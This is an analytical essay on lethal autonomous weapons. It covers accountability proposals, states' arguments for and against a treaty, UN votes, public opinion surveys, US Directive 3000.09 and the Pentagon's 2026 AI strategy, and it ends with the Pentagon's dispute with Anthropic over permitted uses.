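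Compensation can work at this scale even when nobody is at fault. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has argued for "war torts", which would make states pay for such harm without proof that an individual committed a crime. Simpson and Müller likewise accept that a drug company may owe compensation for a side effect even if it was right to sell the drug. After shooting down the airliner, the United States paid $300,000 for each victim who had earned a wage. At that rate, 55 deaths would cost $16.5 million, or $16,500 for every weapon launched. Halving the error rate would then save the army $8,250 per weapon, and that incentive might protect bus passengers more than a small chance that somebody goes to prison.

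### Logs and a named officer

Many proposals would require the weapon to record what it detected and a named officer to authorise its use. For the bus, a good record would include the sensor picture, how closely it matched the profile, the test results the officer had read and any reports of civilian traffic. The record could show that the programmer had used hardly any pictures of buses, or that the officer had ignored a warning.

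DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from a US Defense Department centre in Hawaii, argues that human decisions under stress have always been opaque and that AI systems can leave a better record. It adds that this record provides the evidence against a commander rather than absolving him. That is right if someone independent can read it, but the army under suspicion usually holds the records and may have little reason to publish them. A loitering munition also destroys its memory when it explodes, unless it has already sent the data back, which jamming may prevent. Even a complete log may show the software's inputs and outputs without explaining how it got from one to the other.

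A signature makes an officer accountable only if the officer could have refused to sign. A captain who has to authorise 300 launches before dawn, without access to the test results and while a colonel waits for the form, is a scapegoat. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because he takes the blame for a system he had little control over. Sparrow feared that commanders would be treated unjustly in this way.

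In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose a "blank check", in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. This is fairer than blaming the captain, because a general or a minister can read the test results, limit the launches or refuse to sign. It works well for compensation and political consequences, since someone can promise beforehand to pay or resign. It can't create criminal guilt, because a court should not convict a minister of killing eleven people on a bus merely because she volunteered. Her promise would still give her a strong personal reason to ask, before anyone launches the weapon, how often it mistakes buses for troop carriers.

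## What states say in favour of keeping human judgement

On 1 November 2023 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, approved the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* reports that Egypt's delegate, explaining his vote for it, argued that an algorithm can never determine what is ethical, even if it can determine what is legal under international humanitarian law. He also said that an algorithm must not be "in full control" of decisions to kill.

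He accepts that software may one day apply the law correctly, but he still objects to using it. Many other supporters of human judgement argue that software can't apply the law, so better software would weaken their case but not his.

The 2023 resolution asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to collect governments' views, which he did in the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). Klare and Liang (2024), in *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*, count 73 states and 33 civil society organisations whose views the report summarises. The report covers both the potential benefits of the weapons and the concerns about them. In a message to diplomats in New York in May 2025, Guterres called machines that can kill without human control "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant" and asked for a ban.

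### Ethical arguments

Austria has led the diplomatic effort for a treaty. It told the Secretary-General that its April 2024 conference in Vienna had over 1,000 participants, including delegates from 144 states. Austria's foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, said at the conference that the decision about who lives and who dies must stay in human hands.

Pakistan made an ethical case much earlier. In May 2013 it became the first state to call for a ban, and it later told the CCW that machines lack compassion and intuition and would make war more inhumane. But a machine without compassion makes war more inhumane only if the soldiers it replaces would have shown some. Schallenberg's claim doesn't depend on how soldiers behave, because it is about who may decide.

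Diplomats have only a few minutes to speak and mostly assert the dignity argument without setting out its steps, so they don't explain why artillery is acceptable under it. Their speeches are still evidence of how widely governments share the concern. In a separate vote, the committee approved a paragraph recognising that military AI and autonomy raise humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical concerns, by 151 votes to none with 11 abstentions. Even Russia, which opposed the resolution as a whole, did not vote against that paragraph. However, governments can agree that such weapons raise ethical concerns without agreeing to give up any particular one.

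### Legal arguments

Brazil, Chile and Mexico argued for a binding treaty based on human control in a 2021 joint paper to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Supporters of such a treaty say that international humanitarian law places its duties on people. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, for example, requires precautions from "those who plan or decide upon an attack". On this reading, if an army leaves the assessment of civilian harm to software, nobody is carrying out that duty.

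The wording requires a human to judge the attack, but it doesn't settle how specific that judgement must be. An officer who launches a Harpy has also planned and decided on an attack. Supporters therefore have good reason to want a new treaty, since the existing text doesn't give them everything they want.

Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948, so it depends on international law more than most countries. In February 2023 it hosted a conference in Belén, where more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states called for a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for the same combination of prohibition and regulation in November 2026. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) quotes him telling the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) that even war has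 limits.

Supporters often cite the CCW's 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which shows that governments can ban a weapon before it has spread. But armies gave up little by forgoing lasers meant to blind people, whereas autonomy solves the problem of jamming and saves operators.

### Security arguments

A paragraph in the 2023 resolution warned of an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of autonomous weapons to non-state groups. Only India voted against the paragraph, and 149 states voted for it. By 2025 the text also mentioned miscalculation, escalation and humanitarian crises, according to *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of groups that campaign for a treaty.

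"Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said during the CCW talks in November 2026, the Singaporean broadcaster Channel NewsAsia reported. Before those talks, Brazil had joined Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in proposing that negotiations begin. Once an army has bought thousands of weapons and trained its troops to rely on them, it will resist giving them up. But diplomats who write rules early have to guess which weapons will matter. In 2014, for example, they might have written a lot about humanoid robots and little about fifty-dollar guidance modules.

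Mexico has reason to fear the spread of this technology because its drug cartels already drop explosives from drones. A rule on human judgement would do little to restrain the cartels directly, since they aren't parties to treaties. It could still help Mexico if it led governments to make and stockpile fewer weapons that somebody might steal or resell, though controls on explosives and components would probably help more.

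Warnings of an arms race can also make a government less willing to support a treaty. If it fears a neighbour will build autonomous weapons, it may support a ban, build its own, or do both in case the ban fails. Pakistan and India both used attack drones and loitering munitions in their four-day conflict of May 2025, twelve years after Pakistan first called for a ban.

### States that expect to be the targets

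Pakistan has also warned the CCW of "one-sided killing", in which a state with autonomous weapons kills people who cannot strike back at its forces. By most estimates, American drones killed at least 2,000 people in Pakistan's border regions between 2004 and 2018. Human pilots flew those drones from thousands of miles away, so the strikes are evidence about unequal risk rather than about autonomy.

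Smaller states have made similar arguments in groups. The Caribbean Community, which consists mostly of small island states, called for a binding treaty in a declaration adopted in Trinidad in September 2023. The West African bloc ECOWAS did the same in Freetown in April 2024. Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of submissions to the United Nations Secretary-General pursuant to Resolution 78/241* (2024) lists both groups among the organisations that replied to the Secretary-General. Few of their members could build a large swarm, but criminals and rebels in their territory could buy or assemble a small one.

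Latin American states have also warned of bias in the data. Engineers would probably train targeting software on pictures from the countries that pay for it, but an army might use it elsewhere. The computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found in 2018 that commercial programs misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women in up to 35% of photographs, and of lighter-skinned men in less than 1%. Developers have since reduced such gaps, so bias is a stronger reason to test a weapon on the people it will encounter than to ban it permanently.

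But autonomy can also help the weaker side. Ukraine wants it because Russia has more soldiers, and Ukraine has used cheap drones to destroy equipment worth far more than the drones themselves. Haiti, a member of the Caribbean Community, began attacking gangs with explosive drones in 2025 because its police could not retake the capital. Those drones have also killed civilians.

Requiring human judgement might also be easiest for rich states. If a hypothetical treaty required a trained officer to review every strike for ten minutes, an army with 2,000 such officers could approve 12,000 strikes an hour, while one with 20 could approve 120. The rich army would also have better pictures to review. The rule would protect the people of a weak state by limiting how many strikes either army could make and by making each one more careful, but it would not make the two armies equal.

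### States that want both the weapons and the rules

Ukraine has perhaps the strongest reason of any country to resist limits, since Russia invaded it and it uses more drones than almost anyone. Yet LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site summarising a Guardian report, lists Ukraine among the states that supported or were willing to accept a new protocol in November 2026. This doesn't show that Ukraine wants a protocol, and the rules might exempt most of what it uses. Still, Ukraine did not side with the opponents, even though the war gave it an easy excuse to do so.

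In 2019 France's defence minister, Florence Parly, said France refused to entrust life-and-death decisions to a fully autonomous machine. Two years later her ministry's ethics committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted "partially autonomous" ones under certain conditions. In these, software may take over some steps in an attack within limits that a commander has set.

The distinction is reasonable, but its practical effect depends almost entirely on where France draws the line. France's policy defines "fully autonomous" machines as ones that could change their own mission or rules of operation without human approval, and no sensible commander would want one. A state can therefore sincerely oppose such machines while building something like the Hornet.

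### China's position

China appears to support a ban more clearly than any other major military power. In December 2016 it told the CCW that it favoured a binding protocol modelled on the one against blinding lasers. In April 2018 its delegates said they supported a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons, then explained that they meant a ban on using them, not on developing them.

The definition China offered in 2018 is extremely narrow. A weapon had to have five characteristics:

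- it is lethal;
- no human being intervenes at any point while it carries out its task;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets;
- it learns from its surroundings and develops beyond what people expected.

China's definition does not cover the tiny drones that Russell describes. They are lethal and need no supervision, but they select particular kinds of people instead of killing regardless of target, and they don't need to learn in flight. A manufacturer could also avoid the ban by adding a switch that turns the weapon off. The definition therefore resembles the 2017 British doctrine, which used the word "autonomous" only for systems that nobody had.

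In 2022 China proposed dividing autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. It applied the five characteristics only to the unacceptable ones. Acceptable weapons could have a high degree of autonomy as long as they stayed under human control, complied with international humanitarian law and allowed people to suspend them at any time.

Under the last condition, a drone that finds its own target after losing its radio link isn't acceptable, because nobody can suspend it. But it doesn't count as unacceptable either if it attacks only tanks and never learns. The proposal sets no rules for weapons that fall between the two groups, which include many of those armies are most eager to buy.

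One explanation is that China wants the reputation of supporting a ban without giving up anything its armed forces plan to build. Its support for a treaty may also put pressure on the United States. Another explanation is that Chinese leaders dislike weapons they can't control, which would be natural for a party that insists on commanding its army. In November 2024 President Xi agreed with President Biden that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, so China accepts the principle in at least one important case. Two months earlier, though, it had declined to endorse a non-binding document on responsible military AI at a summit in Seoul. Its choices fit the first explanation slightly better, but China could have both motives.

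China also abstained on the General Assembly's resolution in 2023, when it could have voted for a text that demanded nothing beyond a report.

### Votes in the General Assembly

The First Committee votes on each resolution before the full Assembly (the plenary) does. The table shows total votes for, against and abstaining.

| Year | First Committee | Plenary |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
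| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
| 2026 | 163 in favour | expected in December |

Austria and 43 co-sponsors put forward the 2023 resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots (2024). The committee's 2026 total comes from Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The plenary usually considers the committee's texts in early December, the timing given in UA.News' *UN Committee Backs Japan’s Nuclear Disarmament Resolution* (2026) for another resolution the committee approved in the same session.

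The share of votes in favour stayed between 90% and 93% in all six votes up to 2025. The number of votes in favour fell sharply between committee and plenary in 2023 and rose again in 2024, mostly because attendance changed. In 2023, 177 delegations voted in the committee and 167 in the plenary. In 2024, 184 voted in the plenary.

The resolutions asked for more each year, so steady support for them means a little more than it seems to. The 2023 resolution requested a report. The 2024 resolution arranged talks in New York that all UN members could attend, as Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) notes. The 2025 resolution called on the CCW to complete the elements of an agreement with a view to future negotiations. The United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) records that it passed in the plenary on 1 December. The resolutions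 are not binding, so a government could vote for all of them without changing its weapons programme.

The United States voted for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024 but against the one of 2025. The change is smaller than it looks, because the American delegate said in 2023 that her country would oppose any effort to take the subject away from the CCW's experts. She supported that year's text because she thought a report from the Secretary-General could be useful. By 2025 the United States had a different president, and the text had moved closer to a treaty. The American vote that year also reflected a wider rejection of UN involvement in military AI. In the same session the United States and Russia opposed a broader resolution on military AI, which the committee approved by 166 votes to 5, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

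In 2023, India, Mali, Niger, Russia and Belarus voted against the resolution in committee. A year later, only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. North Korea had abstained in 2023.

The vote counts also don't reflect states' size or strength. India and China, which did not vote in favour in 2023, together have over a third of the world's people. The votes show that most governments want limits on autonomous weapons, but the governments whose restraint would matter most are overrepresented among those that didn't vote in favour.

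### What the public thinks

Supporters of a treaty say the public is on their side, and much of their evidence comes from Ipsos polls. In 2017, 56% of respondents in 23 countries opposed using lethal autonomous weapons in war. In 2018, 61% of respondents in 26 countries did, and the share was the same in 2020. Majorities in the United States, Britain, Russia and China opposed the weapons in the 2018 survey. Asked why, two thirds of opponents said machines should not be allowed to kill, and just over half said the weapons would be unaccountable. Campaigners against the weapons commissioned that survey, and the set of countries changed each time, so the rise from 56% to 61% may not reflect a change of mind.

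For the 2026 study by Jungherr and colleagues, Ipsos questioned 1,000 adults in each of nine countries between late January and early March 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a scale from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three were non-lethal: analysing satellite images, recommending evacuation routes and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The other three were identifying targets for future air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and operating a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

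In every country, people rated the non-lethal uses higher on average than the lethal ones. Among the lethal uses, ratings fell most when the software no longer needed a person.

Respondents also rated how strongly they agreed that machines should never be allowed to decide about life and death without human control. The table shows their average agreement, again out of 7, alongside their ratings of three of the uses.

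| Country | Analyse satellite images | Suggest attack options | Destroy enemy units without human intervention | Agree that machines should never decide on life and death alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 5.08 | 4.45 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.80 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.58 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.83 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.39 | 4.93 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
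| Italy | 5.19 | 4.93 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.12 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.50 | 5.40 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.28 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

The last two columns are hard to reconcile. People everywhere agreed strongly that machines should never make such decisions alone, yet only the British rated a system that does so below the midpoint. This may be partly because the survey described a *defence* system destroying enemy *units*, which sounds more like shooting down missiles than hunting people. Jungherr and colleagues expect that a description of an attacking weapon would have drawn more opposition. It is also easy to agree with a principle when the question mentions no enemy.

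The same wording may explain why these results look so different from the older ones. Ipsos asked people whether they supported or opposed "lethal autonomous weapons systems", a phrase that encourages opposition. In China, 60% opposed them in 2018, but in 2026 the average rating of the defence system was almost a point above the midpoint. Chinese opinion may have changed, but nobody has repeated the same question to check.

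Jungherr and colleagues also found that people who expect AI to benefit society were much more favourable to its military uses, as were people who accept the use of military force in general. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy made almost no difference to views of the six uses taken together. It was associated with lower support for the fully autonomous system, but even there the association with optimism about AI was roughly four times as strong. People who worried more about the risks of AI were slightly more supportive of military AI. They may think that their country needs a dangerous technology if its enemies will have it, but the survey can't test this.

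The averages probably overstate support somewhat. Respondents could say they were unable to judge, and 28.5% of French respondents did so for all six uses, compared with 6.6% of Chinese respondents. Those who rated none of the uses tended to be more opposed to lethal autonomy in principle, so leaving them out raises the average. The gap between Chinese and European ratings may also partly reflect how people in different countries use a seven-point scale.

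The survey also did not cover Russia, Ukraine, Israel, India, or any country in Africa or Latin America. It did not include the people Pakistan and ECOWAS describe as the likely targets.

The study supports the fairly modest claim that people consistently prefer human control of lethal force, most firmly when the question is about principle. It doesn't show that they find every autonomous weapon abhorrent. A government that cites public conscience could use these results to defend a rule requiring human judgement, but would struggle to use them to argue against a ship's missile defences.

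### How far interest explains these positions

Most of the states that support a treaty have no large programme of autonomous weapons, so they would give up little under a ban, and it might restrain a state they fear. Their votes are therefore weak evidence of how strongly they hold their convictions.

Egypt and Cuba object to machines that kill without human control, but they make an exception for anti-personnel mines, which they already rely on. A mine has no algorithm, but it also kills without a person choosing the victim. At the same meeting where Egypt's delegate spoke about algorithms, he criticised the treaty banning these mines for ignoring their possible legitimate military uses, especially by countries with long borders. Cuba, which has supported a ban on autonomous weapons since 2014, told the meeting that it keeps the right to use mines because of American hostility.

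Austria, Costa Rica and Mexico are more consistent supporters, having joined the bans on anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. Self-interest may still play a part, since none of the three expects to fight a large war. But Austria and Mexico gave up mines and cluster munitions that their armies could have used.

A crude theory of self-interest also predicts more opposition than there was. Britain, France and South Korea all have advanced arms industries, yet they voted for the 2023 resolution. They may have judged that a yes vote would not harm their interests, or they may expect a treaty to allow the supervised weapons they want and restrict the cheap, crude ones that others could use against them.

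Pakistan would benefit if other states gave up autonomous weapons, but that doesn't make its argument wrong. Whether such weapons make one-sided killing easier depends on the weapons themselves. Pakistan's former president Pervez Musharraf admitted in 2013 that his government had secretly agreed to some American drone strikes. His admission makes Pakistan's outrage less convincing, but it doesn't change what the strikes did to the people under them. Those people also have an interest in not being killed, and that is the interest the laws of war are supposed to protect.

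If a state says that its officers will always exercise judgement, or that it opposes a weapon it is still developing, its own interests give other states good reason to ask for evidence. A state's weapons purchases are better evidence than its votes. Chile joined Austria and Brazil in proposing a binding treaty in 2018, but it has also imported the Harpy from Israel. Chile could argue that the Harpy is under meaningful human control because it attacks only radars, in an area an officer has chosen. If other supporters of the treaty agree, it would ban considerably less than their speeches suggest.

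## What the opposing states say, and the replies

The United States, Russia, Israel, India and Türkiye oppose a binding treaty on autonomous weapons for now, but all five accept that people should keep some control over such weapons. They differ on how much control people should keep and what they would accept instead of a treaty.

The American position has changed most. In 2021 the US delegation proposed a non-binding code of conduct to the CCW. Two years later the United States and six allies, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, proposed draft articles that restated what IHL already forbids and suggested limits on a weapon's targets, area and duration. In November 2025 the United States and Israel both voted against a UN resolution on military AI that called for little more than a three-day meeting. The US delegation said the resolution could lead to "a global governance regime designed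 to institute centralized control over a critical technology", the Arms Control Association reported.

Russia has been more consistent. It tells the CCW that people should control these weapons but that each state should decide how, which would leave nothing for a treaty to require. Israel puts more weight on the weapons' military and humanitarian advantages. India calls a treaty premature and has asked that any rules not widen the technological gap between states. Türkiye, whose industry makes the Kargu drones, has described weapons without meaningful human control as undesirable. But it also opposed banning systems that nobody had built and attached reservations to the UN experts' text in 2026. A government that calls a treaty premature can still sign one later, though it could use the same argument to delay for decades.

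### Whether existing law is enough

All five governments argue that IHL already applies to every weapon. If a drone can't tell soldiers from civilians, an army that sends it into a town is already breaking the law. General rules may also last longer than rules about a particular technology. In 1899 the Hague peace conference banned dropping explosives from balloons for five years, and several great powers refused to renew the ban in 1907, when aircraft had begun to look useful.

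The usual reply is that general rules don't remove the need for specific ones. A law against careless driving covers someone who drives through a village at 120 kilometres an hour, but countries still set speed limits, because drivers disagree about what is careless and police can measure speed. IHL sets no specific limits on how long a weapon may search for targets or how large an area it may cover, so under the same duty of precaution, one commander could allow a search of ten minutes and another ten hours.

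Four of the five governments (the United States, Israel, India and Türkiye) also never became parties to Additional Protocol I of 1977, which contains much of the law they rely on. The protocol sets out the precautions in most detail and obliges its parties to review new weapons. The four governments accept the basic duties of distinction and proportionality as binding on everyone, and the United States has reviewed its weapons since the 1970s under its own policy. But each government carries out its own reviews and seldom publishes them, so other states usually cannot check the results.

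The argument works well against a treaty that would only repeat IHL, but it doesn't count against human judgement. The Pentagon's own law of war manual places the legal duties on people rather than weapons, as do supporters of a treaty.

### Whether machines would make fewer mistakes

In a 2018 paper to the CCW on the humanitarian benefits of autonomous weapons technology, the United States proposed, among other things, munitions that disarm themselves when they miss and software that warns commanders about civilians. Russia argued in 2019 that highly automated weapons could hit military targets more accurately and so hit fewer civilians by mistake. If the two states are right, a ban would lead to civilian deaths that these weapons would have prevented.

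Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, which blocks attacks that break the laws of war, is the most detailed design behind this claim. An attack that breaks no rule still needs a positive reason, such as an order to attack this type of target in this area. If the plan passes both tests, the governor looks for the munition and firing position that should harm the fewest civilians, and blocks the attack if the harm would still be excessive. Another part of the system keeps a score of unexpected damage and takes weapons out of use as the score rises.

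Arkin and two colleagues demonstrated the governor in a 2009 simulation based on a case from 2006, when an American drone filmed a large group of Taliban fighters at a funeral and the Americans held their fire. In the simulation, the governor also prevented an attack on the men in the cemetery. But the researchers had already entered the cemetery's location and identified the men as enemies. In the field, the governor could apply the rules only to the data from its sensors, and the hard part is making that data accurate.

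Accurate test results can still mislead, because whether a weapon spares civilians depends at least as much on where an army uses it as on its error rate. Suppose software recognises 95% of fighters and mistakes 2% of civilians for fighters (the figures are invented). At a front-line position with 1,000 soldiers and ten civilians, it would mark 950 soldiers and probably no civilians. In a town with 100 fighters and 9,900 civilians, it would mark 95 fighters and 198 civilians, so about two thirds of its targets would be civilians. The manufacturer could quote the same error rate for both places.

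There is little field data, and no army has published a comparison of autonomous weapons and soldiers doing the same task. CSIS's estimates from Ukraine measure how often a drone hits the vehicle its pilot chose, but not how often the pilot chose the right one.

The evidence from older automated weapons is mixed. According to John Hawley, an army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot system, American Patriot batteries shot at 11 targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Two were allied aircraft, including the British Tornado. Crews were formally in charge, so people were partly responsible for those errors.

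The Sensor Fuzed Weapon, which American bombers used in the same war, is closer to what the 2018 paper describes. The bomb scatters 40 small warheads, each designed to detect the heat and shape of a vehicle and to destroy or disarm itself if it detects none. The maker claimed that fewer than 1% would remain dangerous on the ground. In 2015, Human Rights Watch found unexploded warheads in Yemen, where Saudi Arabia and its allies had used the weapon. Nobody counted the warheads that worked, so this doesn't give a failure rate, but it is a good reason to ask for evidence from the field before relying on a manufacturer's figure.

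Arkin himself wanted a moratorium until the weapons could be shown to protect civilians better than soldiers do, so his work is weak support for doing nothing. He thought they might eventually meet that standard, partly because soldiers act out of fear and anger. The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams would have been the obvious people to collect the evidence, but Hegseth has cut most of their staff.

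The accuracy argument could in time become very strong, and it would then count against human judgement itself. At present it rests on forecasts.

### Jamming and speed

Opponents of a treaty say that armies could not follow a rule requiring human approval when their communications are jammed or missiles are incoming, so they would either lose the battle or ignore the rule.

The opposing states are right about missile defence, and most supporters of a treaty would exempt it. Jamming leaves more room for human judgement than their argument implies. Both armies in Ukraine fly large numbers of drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect. The cable adds weight, can snag on trees and usually limits the drone to a few tens of kilometres, so it is unsuitable for long-range attacks. At short range, though, an army can often keep a person connected to the weapon if it is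 willing to pay for the link.

The effect of losing the link also depends on when it fails. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers its last two kilometres in 72 seconds. If a pilot marks a tank just before jamming starts at that distance, his decision is little more than a minute old when the drone hits. A drone that flies 200 kilometres at 150 kilometres an hour and then looks for a target acts on a decision at least 80 minutes old. A rule could allow the first kind of attack and restrict the second.

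Some American officers expect to need more than this. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, can imagine AI choosing what to hit, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). He added that people would first need confidence that it would deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered". That condition concerns testing, and he didn't say who would decide when the weapons had met it.

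### Fear of losing to a less scrupulous enemy

A government that does not know whether its rival will build autonomous weapons has a reason to build them either way, because it will want its own if the rival has them and would gain an advantage if the rival does not. Each side therefore builds, and both may end up poorer and less safe than if neither had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Supporters of a treaty think this dilemma is why states need one, while opponents think it would make a treaty fail.

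Recent events support the opponents' case. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland all decided to leave the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. These democracies had long supported such treaties, but they feared a Russian invasion and concluded that keeping the ban would leave them at too great a disadvantage, because Russia had never joined the treaty.

Bans on other weapons have survived worse conditions. Germany had large stocks of nerve gas in the Second World War but did not use them on the battlefield, partly because it expected retaliation. Both sides held back because each could respond in kind, and states could also respond in kind to many uses of autonomous weapons.

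The argument also depends on the assumption that requiring human judgement would put an army at a serious disadvantage. An army that needs officers to set narrow limits before launch and to approve attacks on people will lose some speed, but it can still build drones by the million. American officials deny that they have to choose between military AI and human judgement. In NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, a Pentagon official says that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. If that is true and the Pentagon expects it to stay true, the United States would give up very little by signing a treaty that required it. But it may not stay true, since the revised targeting doctrine in the same report states that fast wars and rivals' progress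 may require "completely autonomous systems".

### Verifying a ban on software

Inspectors can count missile silos, but they can't tell from the outside whether a drone needs a pilot's approval to fire, and an engineer could remove that requirement with an update overnight. A government that kept its promise to require approval would have no way to know whether its rival was doing the same.

States do sometimes cheat on weapons treaties. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which has no inspections, and then ran a secret biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

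Verification doesn't have to be perfect, though, to make cheating a bad bet. Suppose a secret violation is worth 10 to a government if nobody finds out, and costs it 40 in sanctions and lost allies if somebody does. With d as the chance of discovery, cheating pays when

10(1 − d) > 40d

which is true only if d is below 20%. If the weapons would win a war, so that the gain is 400, the chance of discovery has to exceed about 91% to deter cheating. The two arguments are therefore connected. The more decisive autonomous weapons are, the better the verification has to be, and people who say that the weapons will decide the next war have good reason to be strict about it.

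Discovery is probably easier after an attack than before one. Ukrainian specialists learned a lot from the computers in Russian wreckage. In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who support arms control, proposed a more systematic method based on logs of sensor data and approvals. The army would keep each log secret but give an international body its hash, a short code calculated from the file. The hash reveals nothing about the contents, and changing a single word in the file would produce a different hash. If somebody later alleged an unlawful attack, inspectors could ask for the log and check it against the hash to see whether anyone had altered it.

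The method would catch an army that rewrote its records after a scandal, but not one that never logged the attack or faked an approval at the time. It also can't show whether the officer thought about the strike before approving it. States could add rules about things that are easier to see, such as stockpile sizes, automatic launchers and small weapons built to kill individuals.

A treaty limited to use would need less inspection than one banning development. Governments that prefer national policies or voluntary declarations have little basis for objecting that a treaty would be hard to verify, because nobody can verify those either.

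### Which arguments count against human judgement

The claims that existing law is enough and that nobody could verify a ban are arguments only against a treaty. A government could believe both and still require its own officers to approve every strike.

If the accuracy argument and the argument from jamming and speed are sound, requiring a person's approval makes some attacks worse or impossible, and an army would be wrong to insist on it even if no treaty required it. Both arguments still allow human judgement about where and when to launch a weapon.

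Fear of losing can lead a government to either position, depending on how much it thinks a rule would disadvantage it. Opposing states often use all of these arguments in one speech, which makes their position sound more hostile to human judgement than it usually is. Combining the arguments also hides a conflict between them, because a government can't easily claim both that its officers will always be in charge and that modern war is too fast for them.

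### What American policy requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and updated it in January 2023. Under the directive, autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a person to approve each strike, though many people read it that way. An American government paper of 2018 explained that "appropriate" is flexible and can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. The judgement can be about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, so an officer who sends a drone to find tanks in a valley could satisfy the directive without seeing any of the tanks.

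The directive is stricter about testing. The weapon has to work in realistic conditions against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. It has to finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and if it can't, it has to stop or ask the operator. If the software changes, for example because it has learned from new data, engineers have to test it again.

Senior officials must also review most new autonomous weapons twice. Before formal development starts, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretaries for policy and for research must approve the weapon. Before troops receive it, the vice chairman and the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition must approve it. The deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. The directive doesn't cover mines or cyber weapons, and supervised weapons that defend a ship or a base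 against sudden attack don't need the senior review. Congress has required the Pentagon to notify it of waivers and changes to the directive, and to report each year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

This is more than most countries have published, and it probably stops some bad ideas early. Its weakness is that the Pentagon writes the rule, applies it and can change it. President Trump ordered a change on 5 June 2026, in a memorandum known as NSPM-11. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by the end of November. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions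 need updating. That would be a fairly modest revision, and dropping the senior review would matter far more.

### The AI strategy of January 2026

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 left Directive 3000.09 in force but aimed to make the department "an 'AI-first' warfighting force" (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). Officials were to put new commercial models into service within 30 days of release and to write permission for "any lawful use" into AI contracts within 180 days. Hegseth accepted the risk of imperfect AI because he thought moving too slowly was riskier.

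Later decisions were consistent with this. According to the targeting doctrine approved in April, people currently start an action, but in future systems AI is expected to start it while people monitor. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, under a four-star officer, to build and supply autonomous systems for all the armed forces, as The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

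Staffing to check such systems has not kept up with their growth. Hegseth cut the Pentagon's independent testing office by about half in 2025. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects for a report in October 2026. Officials from four projects said their requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and officials from three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. The division that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten posts. KJZZ notes that some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small sample. But a directive that relies on thorough testing can work only if enough people are available to do it.

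### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The demand for "any lawful use" led to an open dispute with Anthropic, whose model Claude the Pentagon was using on classified networks. Anthropic allowed Claude to help with weapons development, foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). The company refused two uses, lethal autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

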